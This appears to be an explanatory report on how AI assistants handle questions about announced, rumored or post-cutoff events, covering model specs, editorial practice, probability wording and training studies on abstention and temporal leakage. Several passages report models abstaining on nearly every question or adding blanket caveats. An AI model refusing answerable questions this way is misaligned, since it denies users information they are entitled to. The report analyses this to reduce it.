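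The export notice is newer and better written than the Trump notice, which uses the phrase "current president" without a date and so will become false one day unless someone edits it. The export notice gives the dates of the release, the suspension and the return, and states that it is the model's only source for them. It links to Anthropic's statement and adds that there may have been further developments, which the model should search for if it can. An answer to a user could follow the same outline. But each notice covers one event, and Anthropic can't write one for every phone launch.

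### OpenAI's ranking of answers

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, lists outdated information and predictions as separate causes of uncertainty. OpenAI (2025) asks assistants to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

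A ranking alone can't determine when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse one outcome is than another. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8 and no answer 0. A hedged wrong answer costs *b* points and a confident wrong one costs *c*. If the model's date is right with probability *p*, a hedged date beats no date when

0.8*p* > (1 − *p*) × *b*, or *p*/(1 − *p*) > *b*/0.8.

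A plain date beats a hedged one when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c* > 0.8*p* − (1 − *p*) × *b*, or *p*/(1 − *p*) > (*c* − *b*)/0.2.

The table applies these conditions to two kinds of question, with invented costs.

| Question | Costs (*b*, *c*) | Give no date | Give a hedged date | Give a plain date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone launch | 0.5, 1 | Below 38% | 38–71% | Above 71% |
| Voter registration deadline | 3, 9 | Below 79% | 79–97% | Above 97% |

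Confidence of 75 percent is enough to state a launch date plainly, but not enough to give a registration deadline. This is consistent with OpenAI's advice to be more explicit about uncertainty when a mistake could do serious harm.

An assistant can often do better than any of these three options by reporting the announcement and its date. Even if "The Nova 4 came out in October" is only 70 percent likely to be true, a dated report of the April announcement is almost certain to be. The assistant can then answer confidently instead of giving a hedged guess, but it must also say that it doesn't know whether the phone came out.

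In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. In the recommended answer, the assistant mentions reports of Acme's interest, gives possible reasons and ends by saying that neither company has confirmed anything so far. OpenAI rejects answers in which the assistant only gives the reasons or only says that everything is speculation.

The example says "As of now", which is accurate only if the assistant has just searched. Otherwise, the assistant should give the date of its latest information. The example also leaves the lack of confirmation until last, after the user has read the reasons for a deal that may not exist. Opening with "Neither company has confirmed a deal" would correct the impression the question creates.

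OpenAI has since updated the document, in August 2026, to clarify how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The word "unsupported" is a useful addition because many questions about coming events assume something that nobody has confirmed or disproved.

Google's prompting guide for Gemini 3 gives narrower advice. It suggests that developers state the model's knowledge cutoff and remind it of the current year so that it uses the right year in its search queries. This can help with confusion about the date, but it doesn't help the model tell a leak from an announcement.

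### What encyclopedias and newsrooms do

Under Wikipedia's policy "Wikipedia is not a crystal ball", an article about a scheduled event is acceptable only if the event is important enough and almost certain to take place. Even then, editors should not treat the date as definite until the event happens. The policy excludes speculation and rumors about products, even when a reliable publication prints them.

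The policy also covers names that follow a pattern. Meteorologists choose the names of tropical storms years in advance, but Wikipedia doesn't accept an article about a future storm just because its name is already on the list. The same reasoning applies to the Nova 5 or the Core i9-15900K, because a name that comes next in a series is not evidence that anyone is making the product.

Wikipedia's style guide also discourages words such as "currently" and "soon", since nobody knows when someone will read the article. It recommends "as of" with a date. A language model's training text has the same problem, because people read it months or years later.

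An assistant can't leave out a rumor that a user asks about, as an encyclopedia can, so news agencies are a closer comparison. Reuters tells its journalists to report facts and not rumors, but makes an exception when a rumor is moving a financial market. The rumor is then part of the news, and reporters try to confirm or disprove it. Similarly, when someone asks whether a leak about a phone is true, the assistant should describe the leak and what is known about its origin.

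News agencies also distinguish rumors from information provided by unnamed sources. The Associated Press uses anonymous sources only for information that is vital to a story and that its reporters can't get on the record. The source must be reliable and in a position to know, and opinion and speculation don't qualify. An assistant can check whether an article describes its source. "A person at the company's supplier" is better evidence than "according to leaks", but in both cases the event is still "rumored" until someone responsible for it confirms it.

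### How readers understand "likely"

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the deputy head of the office behind the report, later told a State Department official that he had meant about a 65 percent chance. The official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what chance they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, he recalled in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*.

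American intelligence agencies now use a fixed scale from Intelligence Community Directive 203, in which "likely" and "probable" mean 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. The directive also bars analysts from stating an event's likelihood and their confidence in that judgment in the same sentence. An assistant should likewise separate how likely a launch is from how old its information is. "It will probably launch in October, but I may be wrong" mixes the two.

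A fixed scale works only if readers know it. In *Verbal probabilities*, a 2019 experiment, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues asked 924 people to read sentences containing the directive's terms and estimate the probabilities that the writers meant. Without explanation, only 32 percent of the estimates matched the official ranges. Printing the range in brackets after each term raised this to 66 percent. Providing the scale through a link or a pop-up did not help much.

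Professions also define words like "likely" differently, and someone asking about a phone has probably not read their definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent, so a 60 percent chance is "likely" to an American intelligence analyst but not to an IPCC author.

This makes OpenAI's advice on numbers questionable. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks assistants to use everyday language such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer requests them. The advice makes sense when the model would have to invent the percentage. But when it has a real base rate, as in the January law example, "about one in seven" is just as conversational as "probably" and harder to misunderstand.

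Words for an event's status are less open to interpretation than words for its probability. Two readers may disagree about whether 60 percent is "likely", but they can both look up whether a manufacturer has announced a release date. Vague status words such as "expected" lack this advantage. A website may write that a phone is "expected in October" because the manufacturer announced it, because an analyst predicted it or because the previous model came out in October. An assistant that repeats the word doesn't tell the user who expects the release.

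### The parts of a good answer

A complete answer about a planned or rumored event gives the event's status, who provided the information, how recent it is, what may have changed since, and where to check. These five parts rarely need five sentences. For example, "The manufacturer announced in April that the Nova 4 would come out in October" covers the first three.

The answers below are to questions asked on 6 December 2026. The assistant has no web search, and its training cutoff is the end of May. The phones and the minister are invented.

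| Question | Poor answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| When is the Nova 4 coming out? | The Nova 4 will be released in October 2026. | The manufacturer announced in April that it would come out in October 2026. My information ends in May, so I don't know whether it did. The manufacturer's website should show whether it's on sale. |
| When will its successor come out? | The next Nova is expected in spring 2027. | I don't know of an official date. Up to May there were only rumors about a successor, and the manufacturer hadn't commented on them. Its news page would have any later announcement. |
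| How much does the Nova 4 Mini cost? | The Nova 4 Mini costs $499. | I don't know of a phone called the Nova 4 Mini. It may have been announced after May, when my information ends, or it may have a different name. Where did you see it? |
| Why did the transport minister resign in September? | The transport minister has not resigned. | I can't confirm the resignation, because my information ends in May, when the minister was still in office. A news search should show whether it happened and why. |

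The better answer about the successor gives no season, because the leaks in this example don't agree on one. If they agreed, and the user wanted to know about them, the assistant could add "Several leaks mention spring 2027, but none names a source."

The Nova 4 Mini is the hardest case. Any price the assistant gave would be made up, but it would also have no basis for saying "There is no Nova 4 Mini", since the manufacturer may have announced one in August. Asking where the user saw the name is worthwhile here because a link to the manufacturer's site would show that the phone exists, although "a friend mentioned it" would leave the question open.

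The table shows a denial as the poor answer about the minister, but "The minister resigned over the rail budget" would be just as poor. The better answer avoids both errors and still states that the minister held office in May, which the assistant knows.

An assistant with web search can drop most of the caveats. If it finds reviews and a sales page for the Nova 4, it can answer "It came out on 15 October" and link to the manufacturer's page. It shouldn't send users to check a website it can read itself. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic likewise prefers that the model use its tools rather than ask people to look something up.

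Suppose the search finds only the April announcement. A phone released in October would almost certainly have reviews by December, so their absence is evidence of a delay. The assistant could answer, "It was due in October, but I found no reviews or sales pages, so it probably isn't out yet. I also found no notice of a delay." The last sentence keeps the user from thinking that a delay was announced.

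### Do caveats bury the answer?

Many users dislike caveats. Someone who wants to know when a phone comes out has good reason to be annoyed by a paragraph about how language models work. In March 2026, OpenAI cited user feedback when it changed GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends. Anthropic's request for short disclaimers has the same purpose.

Part of the solution is to put the announced date first, as the better answer about the Nova 4 does, so that a user who reads only one sentence still learns what the plan was. An answer that begins "My knowledge has a cutoff, and I can't predict the future" delays the useful information and may never give it. If the question's premise is unconfirmed, however, the answer should say so first, because the lack of confirmation is the most important thing to tell the user.

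Caveats also lose their value when an assistant adds them to everything. If 20 of 100 answers contain outdated dates and all 100 have a warning, an answer with a warning has a 20 percent chance of being outdated, the same chance it would have without the warning. If the assistant warns about only 30 answers, including 18 of the 20 outdated ones, an answer with a warning has a 60 percent chance of being outdated, compared with about 3 percent for an answer without one.

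Language models do not yet hedge this selectively. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) report that even strong models can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, yet state each one with no hedge or one that doesn't reflect the variation. So users can't assume that an unhedged answer is reliable. Caveats about a missing period are easier to get right, because the model only has to compare two dates and doesn't have to estimate how reliable its recall is.

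There is good evidence that people respond to expressed uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which an AI's apparent confidence affected how much people relied on it. In a 2024 study, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. This seems to be because they accepted fewer of its mistakes, though they still accepted some.

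Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This gives some support for writing "I don't know whether it launched" rather than "Release dates are subject to change", which is true of every product and doesn't show the user what the assistant knows. But the experiment was about medicine, and people may read more carefully about that than about a phone.

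Expressing uncertainty may reduce trust less than developers fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of the decline, and numerical ranges caused little. The experiments used statistics, such as unemployment figures, and the sources were not chatbots, but the result suggests that specific caveats, such as "my information ends in May", are better than general ones.

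In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The study tested longer explanations, not longer warnings, so the effect may not apply to caveats. But it is another reason to doubt that three sentences of caveats protect a user better than one.

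### When a date needs no caveat

An answer can give just the date of an event that happened well before the model's cutoff and received a lot of coverage. "*Avatar: The Way of Water* opened on 16 December 2022" won't change, and mentioning the cutoff would wrongly suggest that the date is in doubt.

An assistant can state some future dates plainly. A total solar eclipse will cross southern Spain and North Africa on 2 August 2027, and no human decision can change that date. The next American presidential term begins on 20 January 2029 because the Constitution sets the date. The assistant should be less definite about who will take office or whether the sky over Spain will be clear.

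When the assistant has just checked a scheduled date on an official page, it usually needs to add only the link. If a cinema lists a film for Friday, "It opens on Friday" is fine, since people know that a cinema could cancel a screening and a mistake would do little harm. For a flight or a court deadline, the assistant should also say when it checked, even if the page is official.

The assistant also doesn't need to repeat a caveat in every answer. Once it has told the user that its information about the Nova 4 ends in May, it can answer a question about the announced screen size directly. If the user then asks whether the phone is worth buying for Christmas, the missing six months matter again, because the assistant doesn't know whether the phone is in the shops.

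## Can training teach a model to mark claims about the future as unconfirmed?

A system prompt can instruct a model not to confirm or deny events after its cutoff, but only if the developer includes that instruction. Training can build such behavior into the model. Researchers have tried this for several related skills: ignoring facts from after a stated date, declining to answer questions about invented events, objecting to false premises and abstaining when uncertain. The models usually improve at the task they were trained on, but the improvement often doesn't carry over to other questions, and some models begin to abstain on questions they could answer correctly.

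### Facts from after a stated date

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer as if it were an earlier date. A person describing Twitter as of 1 May 2015 would mention its 140-character messages and leave out Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022. Language models often mention him anyway. Using facts that became known only after the stated date is called temporal leakage.

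Suppose the model is given a date and may use only facts that were verifiable by then. A fact that became verifiable later is a leak. The stated date is earlier than the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model has read about later events and has to leave them out.

A true statement can therefore be a wrong answer if the stated date is before the event. "Elon Musk acquired Twitter" is acceptable for a stated date in 2023 but not for one in 2020. Judging such an answer requires knowing the stated date as well as reading the text.

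Ding and colleagues argue that this makes ordinary supervised fine-tuning a poor fit. That method trains a model to reproduce example answers that are all valid for their dates, so the model never sees a leak or learns what is wrong with one. They instead trained their models to critique answers. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, received a question, a stated date and a candidate answer. It explained which parts of the answer were acceptable on that date, then gave the verdict "right" or "wrong". The smaller model learned to produce the same explanation and verdict. In the test, it answered questions without writing a critique first.

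The first of two tasks was to give the date of an unexpected event, such as the 2018 rescue of a boys' football team from a cave in Thailand. The prompt gave the current date as 1, 14 or 30 days before the event, so the right reply was "I don't know". The second task was to write a short list of facts about a Wikipedia topic as of an earlier date.

Under the grading instructions for the Wikipedia task, an answer may describe an event after the stated date as scheduled, planned, announced or expected, if people could have known that by the stated date. It may not describe the event as having happened. In one example, the topic was the 2020 Summer Olympics and the stated date was 1 January 2020. GPT-5.4 accepted the statement that the opening ceremony "was planned for July 24, 2020". It rejected the statement that the torch relay "began on March 26, 2020", because on 1 January the relay was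 only scheduled.

The rejected statement turned out to be false, because the organizers postponed the Games two days before the relay was due to start, and the relay began in March 2021. The sentence "The relay was scheduled to begin on 26 March 2020" is still true.

The rule doesn't separate official plans from rumors, since it accepts both "announced" and "expected". The other task's instructions are stricter and reject any specific future date. That makes sense for a cave rescue, which nobody had scheduled. But a model that applied the same rule to the Nova 4, the invented phone from the earlier examples, would refuse to give the manufacturer's published October date.

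### How far leakage fell

Ding and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For the event dates, the table shows the share of answers that revealed the true date. For Wikipedia facts, it shows the share of individual claims that relied on later information and the share that earlier information supported.

| Model and method | Leakage, event dates | Leakage, Wikipedia facts | Accuracy, Wikipedia facts |
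|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain prompt | 76.75% | 21.82% | 61.67% |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 35.50% | 20.79% | 62.18% |
| 7B, critique training | 0.75% | 14.04% | 66.24% |
| 14B, plain prompt | 69.80% | 23.34% | 69.49% |
| 14B, ordinary fine-tuning | 20.75% | 16.32% | 71.01% |
| 14B, critique training | 5.80% | 11.76% | 73.81% |

The paper's main result is that critique training reduced leakage by 41.89 percentage points in the smaller model and 37.79 in the larger one, compared with a plain prompt and averaged across the two tasks. For the smaller model, leakage fell by 76 points on event dates and by less than 8 on Wikipedia facts. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the average reductions were about 21 points for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one.

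The result for event dates is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would have received a perfect score of zero. Every stated date came before the event, and the score counted only leaks. The critiques also encouraged that reply. For the cave rescue, the critique was that the model should have answered "I don't know".

The Wikipedia results are better evidence because accuracy rose as leakage fell, which the models can't have achieved by refusing to answer. They could still have improved by choosing safer facts. Asked about the actress Emma Watson as of January 2011, the untrained model mentioned a United Nations appointment and a university degree, both from 2014. After critique training, the model gave five facts, including that she was 20 and a British actress.

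Having the critiques judge time specifically seems to matter. After training with critiques that checked only whether claims were true, the smaller model's leakage on Wikipedia facts was 22.01 percent, about the same as without training.

Untrained models leaked less when given an explicit limit, such as "Use only information available before May 1, 2009", than when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009". They also leaked less when the limit came before the question rather than after it. The wording mattered much less after critique training. A model trained on one form of the limit and tested on another leaked the event date in 1 to 4.5 percent of cases.

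A system prompt that gives only the present date resembles the weaker wording, because it leaves the model to work out what it may claim. Developers may therefore do better to also tell the model what the date implies, for example that it has not read about anything after May 2026. Ding and colleagues did not test this.

Their models also had to hold back facts they had learned, whereas an assistant asked about the gap period usually has to recognize that it may be missing some. None of the test questions were about future events. A model might learn to write "was scheduled" for a date in the past and still write "will be released" about a phone that was due two months ago, especially since training on shifted years rarely made a model's tenses match the intended year.

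### Learning from better and worse answers

Another method, preference training, gives the model two answers to each question, one better and one worse. A common version, direct preference optimization, tries to minimize

loss = −log σ(β × (*g*(better) − *g*(worse))),

where *g* is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training responds to the difference. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

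Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, used this method with invented events. They wrote detailed records of 41, set mostly between 2030 and 2035, including a typhoon in Japan and the 2034 football World Cup. Their main aim was to add new facts to a model, so they first trained it on made-up news articles about these events. They then used preference training to reinforce the new facts and to stop the model from inventing others.

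For the second purpose, the researchers gave the model an artificial cutoff of December 2035 and asked about further events that appeared in none of the articles. About half of these events were dated 2030 to 2035, and the better answer said that the model had no record of such an event. The others were dated 2036 or later, and the better answer said that they came after the cutoff. In both cases, the worse answer confidently gave invented details. In some pairs, the question was about a detail missing from the model's information on an event, such as the temperature on the day of a hurricane. The better answer then gave the information the model had and said that the detail was missing.

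The two reasons for abstaining are worth distinguishing because a missing record can be evidence against an event only if the event would have happened before the cutoff.

Zheng and colleagues also included pairs in which abstaining was the worse answer because the model had learned the fact. Without such pairs, training would never penalize abstention.

They tested abstention on 258 unanswerable questions and general knowledge on a standard benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The table shows the results after inserting 542 facts.

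| Model | Abstained, before → after | General knowledge, before → after | Correct on the new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% → 83.3% | 44.5% → 43.8% | 73.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77.1% → 65.9% | 40.9% → 37.4% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% → 74.8% | 38.9% → 36.5% | 79.1% |

Llama abstained on six more questions, which could be chance. The same training recipe improved Gemma's results on 21 questions and worsened OLMo's on 29. The score also measures only whether a model abstained, so a model would get full credit for answering "no record" about an event in 2037, even though that answer wrongly suggests the event might be made up.

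In a smaller experiment with Llama, raising the share of abstention examples in the event data from 10 to 50 percent increased the abstention rate by nearly 53 percent and reduced accuracy on answerable questions by 6.2 percent.

The order of the examples had a larger effect. When training switched between the event pairs and general preference data at every step, Llama abstained on only 3 percent of the unanswerable questions and answered 90 percent of the answerable ones correctly. When it switched every 100 steps, the figures were 83 and 78 percent. The researchers suspect that switching at every step diluted the abstention examples.

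None of the better answers in these abstention pairs describes an event as planned. The model learns that an event is either in its records or not, but its records can include an announcement of the Nova 4's launch without confirmation that it launched.

### Training against false premises

A model that only declines to answer doesn't correct a false assumption in the question. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect false premises in questions about images. A program picked out something visible in a photo, wrote a caption about it and generated a question that either assumed the true detail or replaced it with a false one. The model learned first from worked examples, then from rewards for judging the premise correctly, using the required format and giving reasoning that supported its judgment.

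Overall detection by Qwen2.5-VL 7B rose from 75.9 to 79.5 percent. The model was right 86.2 percent of the time when it labeled a premise false, up from 84.0, and 74.9 percent of the time when it labeled one true, up from 70.9. Since both labels became more reliable, the model was not just rejecting more premises, the problem that made weak premise checking harmful in the text-only studies. But a quarter of the premises it accepted were still false, even though the same generator produced the training and test questions.

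The photo also contains the evidence the model needs, unlike a question about a delay after the model's training cutoff. This kind of training could help an assistant compare a question with search results, but it can't supply a missing fact.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ordinary scoring rewards guessing, so several groups have changed the scoring.

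In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, giving 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward *r* for "I don't know". By the same reasoning as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, a model should answer only if its probability of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2, which is 65 percent at *r* = 0.3.

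| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, before | 67.5% | 32.5% | not offered |
| Qwen 3 4B, after | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite 3.3 2B, before | 46.8% | 53.2% | not offered |
| Granite 3.3 2B, after | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Qwen gave far fewer wrong answers, but nearly half of its abstentions replaced answers that would have been right. Granite stopped answering altogether. Always abstaining earned 0.3 points per question, while answering everything would have earned Granite about −0.06, so abstaining was reasonable for a model that couldn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen could separate them to some extent, and it averaged 0.50 points, more than the 0.35 it would have earned by answering everything.

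The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but Granite's drop is too large to be sampling error.

On open-ended mathematics questions, by contrast, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before training. Reinforcement learning alone didn't change that, because it can reward only the answers a model gives. Fine-tuning Granite first on examples in which a random 30 percent of the answers were "I don't know" solved this problem. Wrong answers fell from 54 to 26 percent, but correct answers also fell, from 46 to 35 percent. A model that never writes "It was due in October, but I don't know whether it came out" would probably also need examples of such answers first.

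### Why models start hedging everything

The share of unanswerable questions in the training data can also lead a model to abstain too rarely or too often. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models on questions about who held a position or relationship at a given time, some of which have no answer. For example, the actress Anna Karina had no husband from 1966 to 1967, but GPT-4o named one. When 12.4 percent of the training questions were unanswerable, the model largely ignored the option to abstain. At 50 percent, it always abstained.

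Their main reward scheme suggests why. It gives 1 point for correctly replying "No Answer", up to 2 for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, apart from a small bonus for format. Suppose a model can't tell which questions are answerable. If a share *u* of them is unanswerable, always abstaining earns *u* points on average. Always answering earns (1 − *u*) × *s*, where *s* is the model's average score on the answerable questions. Answering is therefore better when

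*s* > *u*/(1 − *u*).

At 12.4 percent, *s* only has to exceed 0.14, which even a weak model can achieve. At 50 percent, it has to exceed 1, which is half the maximum. Neither mix forces the model to learn to distinguish the two kinds of question.

What the models learned also transferred badly. Before training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading test, and on 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier set of time questions, it abstained on 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones.

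One remedy is to count it as an error when a model needlessly declines to answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) does this for models that answer from supplied documents, aiming to discourage both such abstention and wrong answers.

### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed reward gives a model one level of caution, which can't suit questions about both a phone launch and a voting deadline. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow an accuracy target in the prompt. They used Kalai and colleagues' proposed penalty, so a wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50 percent and 9 points at 90 percent.

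An earlier attempt had failed, and He and colleagues found a likely cause in the training algorithm. Suppose the model writes eight answers, six right and two wrong. At the 50 percent target, the average reward is 0.5, and each wrong answer scores 1.5 points below it. At the 90 percent target, the average is −1.5, and each wrong answer scores 7.5 points below it. The usual algorithm divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.87 in the first case and 4.33 in the second. The result is −1.73 both times, so the larger penalty has no effect.

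The researchers removed this division and gradually scaled down the largest rewards to keep training stable. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from about 19 to about 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. Changing the target had little effect on the other methods they tested. But 81 percent is still short of 90, so asking for 90 percent accuracy makes the model more cautious but doesn't guarantee that accuracy.

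They also compared their method with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence and rewards it for calibration, meaning how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. Models trained with the two methods were similarly well calibrated at this size. For a future event, a stated confidence may be more useful than declining to answer.

Neither method teaches event status. A model may be 95 percent sure that a leaked date is right, and the date is still unconfirmed.

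### A training set for the Nova 4

Training a model to mark plans and rumors as unconfirmed requires examples in which the date and the evidence vary independently. Suppose the Nova 4 went on sale on 15 October 2026, and the question in each example is "When is the Nova 4 coming out?" Each prompt includes the present date and one document, and the model cannot search. The table shows the correct answers.

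| Document | Asked on 1 May 2026 | Asked on 20 October 2026 | Asked on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous leak from March, naming October | A leak from March says October. I haven't seen an official date. | A leak from March named this month. I haven't seen an official date, and I don't know whether it's out. | A leak from March named October. I haven't seen an official date, and I don't know whether it came out. |
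| Manufacturer's announcement from April, naming October | The manufacturer has announced it for October. | The manufacturer announced it for this month. I don't know whether it's out yet. | The manufacturer announced it for October. I don't know whether it came out. |
| Review from 16 October of a phone bought in a shop | No example | It's already out. A reviewer had bought one by 16 October. | It's already out. A reviewer had bought one by 16 October. |

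The second row has three different answers for the same document because the date changes. If the prompts left out the date, the model would be trained on three different answers to identical prompts and could learn only how common each one is. The model also can't get the answers right from the date alone, because those in the last column differ even though they share a date.

Whoever writes the answers must not use hindsight, because that would introduce temporal leakage into the training data too. The phone came out in October, so "It came out in October" is true in all three December examples. But using that answer in the examples based on the leak or the announcement would teach the model to treat plans as outcomes.

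For a similar reason, the example answers about the leak use "I haven't seen an official date" instead of "There is no official date". The manufacturer had announced a date in April, but the model in those examples hadn't seen it.

One cell is empty because a review from October can't exist in May. A program that paired every document with every date would fill that cell anyway, and the model would learn that documents from the future are normal.

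Eight examples about one phone can only illustrate a pattern. A real training set would need thousands, covering laws, films and elections as well as products. It would also need examples of late or canceled launches, because a model trained only on punctual ones might learn that plans always work out.

A model could also wrongly learn from this table to add "I don't know whether it came out" to every answer, because five of the eight answers admit that something is missing. A grader who looks only for false statements might never object to this, even when the model has just read a review of the phone.

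Preference pairs can make this habit useless if each answer is better in one example and worse in another. Take these two answers to the December question:

- A: "It was due in October, but I don't know whether it came out."
- B: "It came out in October."

A is better when the document is the announcement, and B is better when it is the review. Suppose the model ignores the document. The difference *d* = β × (*g*(A) − *g*(B)) is then the same in both examples, and the average loss is

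½ × (−log σ(*d*) − log σ(−*d*)).

This is smallest at *d* = 0, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. That is also the loss before training starts, so the model can't reduce the loss by favoring one answer in general, only by taking the document into account. Similarly, a pair that swaps the better and worse answers between 1 May and 6 December makes the model take the date into account.

The formula doesn't guarantee that the model will apply what it learned to other events. A developer should test the model on products and laws that were not in the training set, and count needless hedges separately from unsupported claims. The test should also include long-settled facts, which the model should still state without a caveat.
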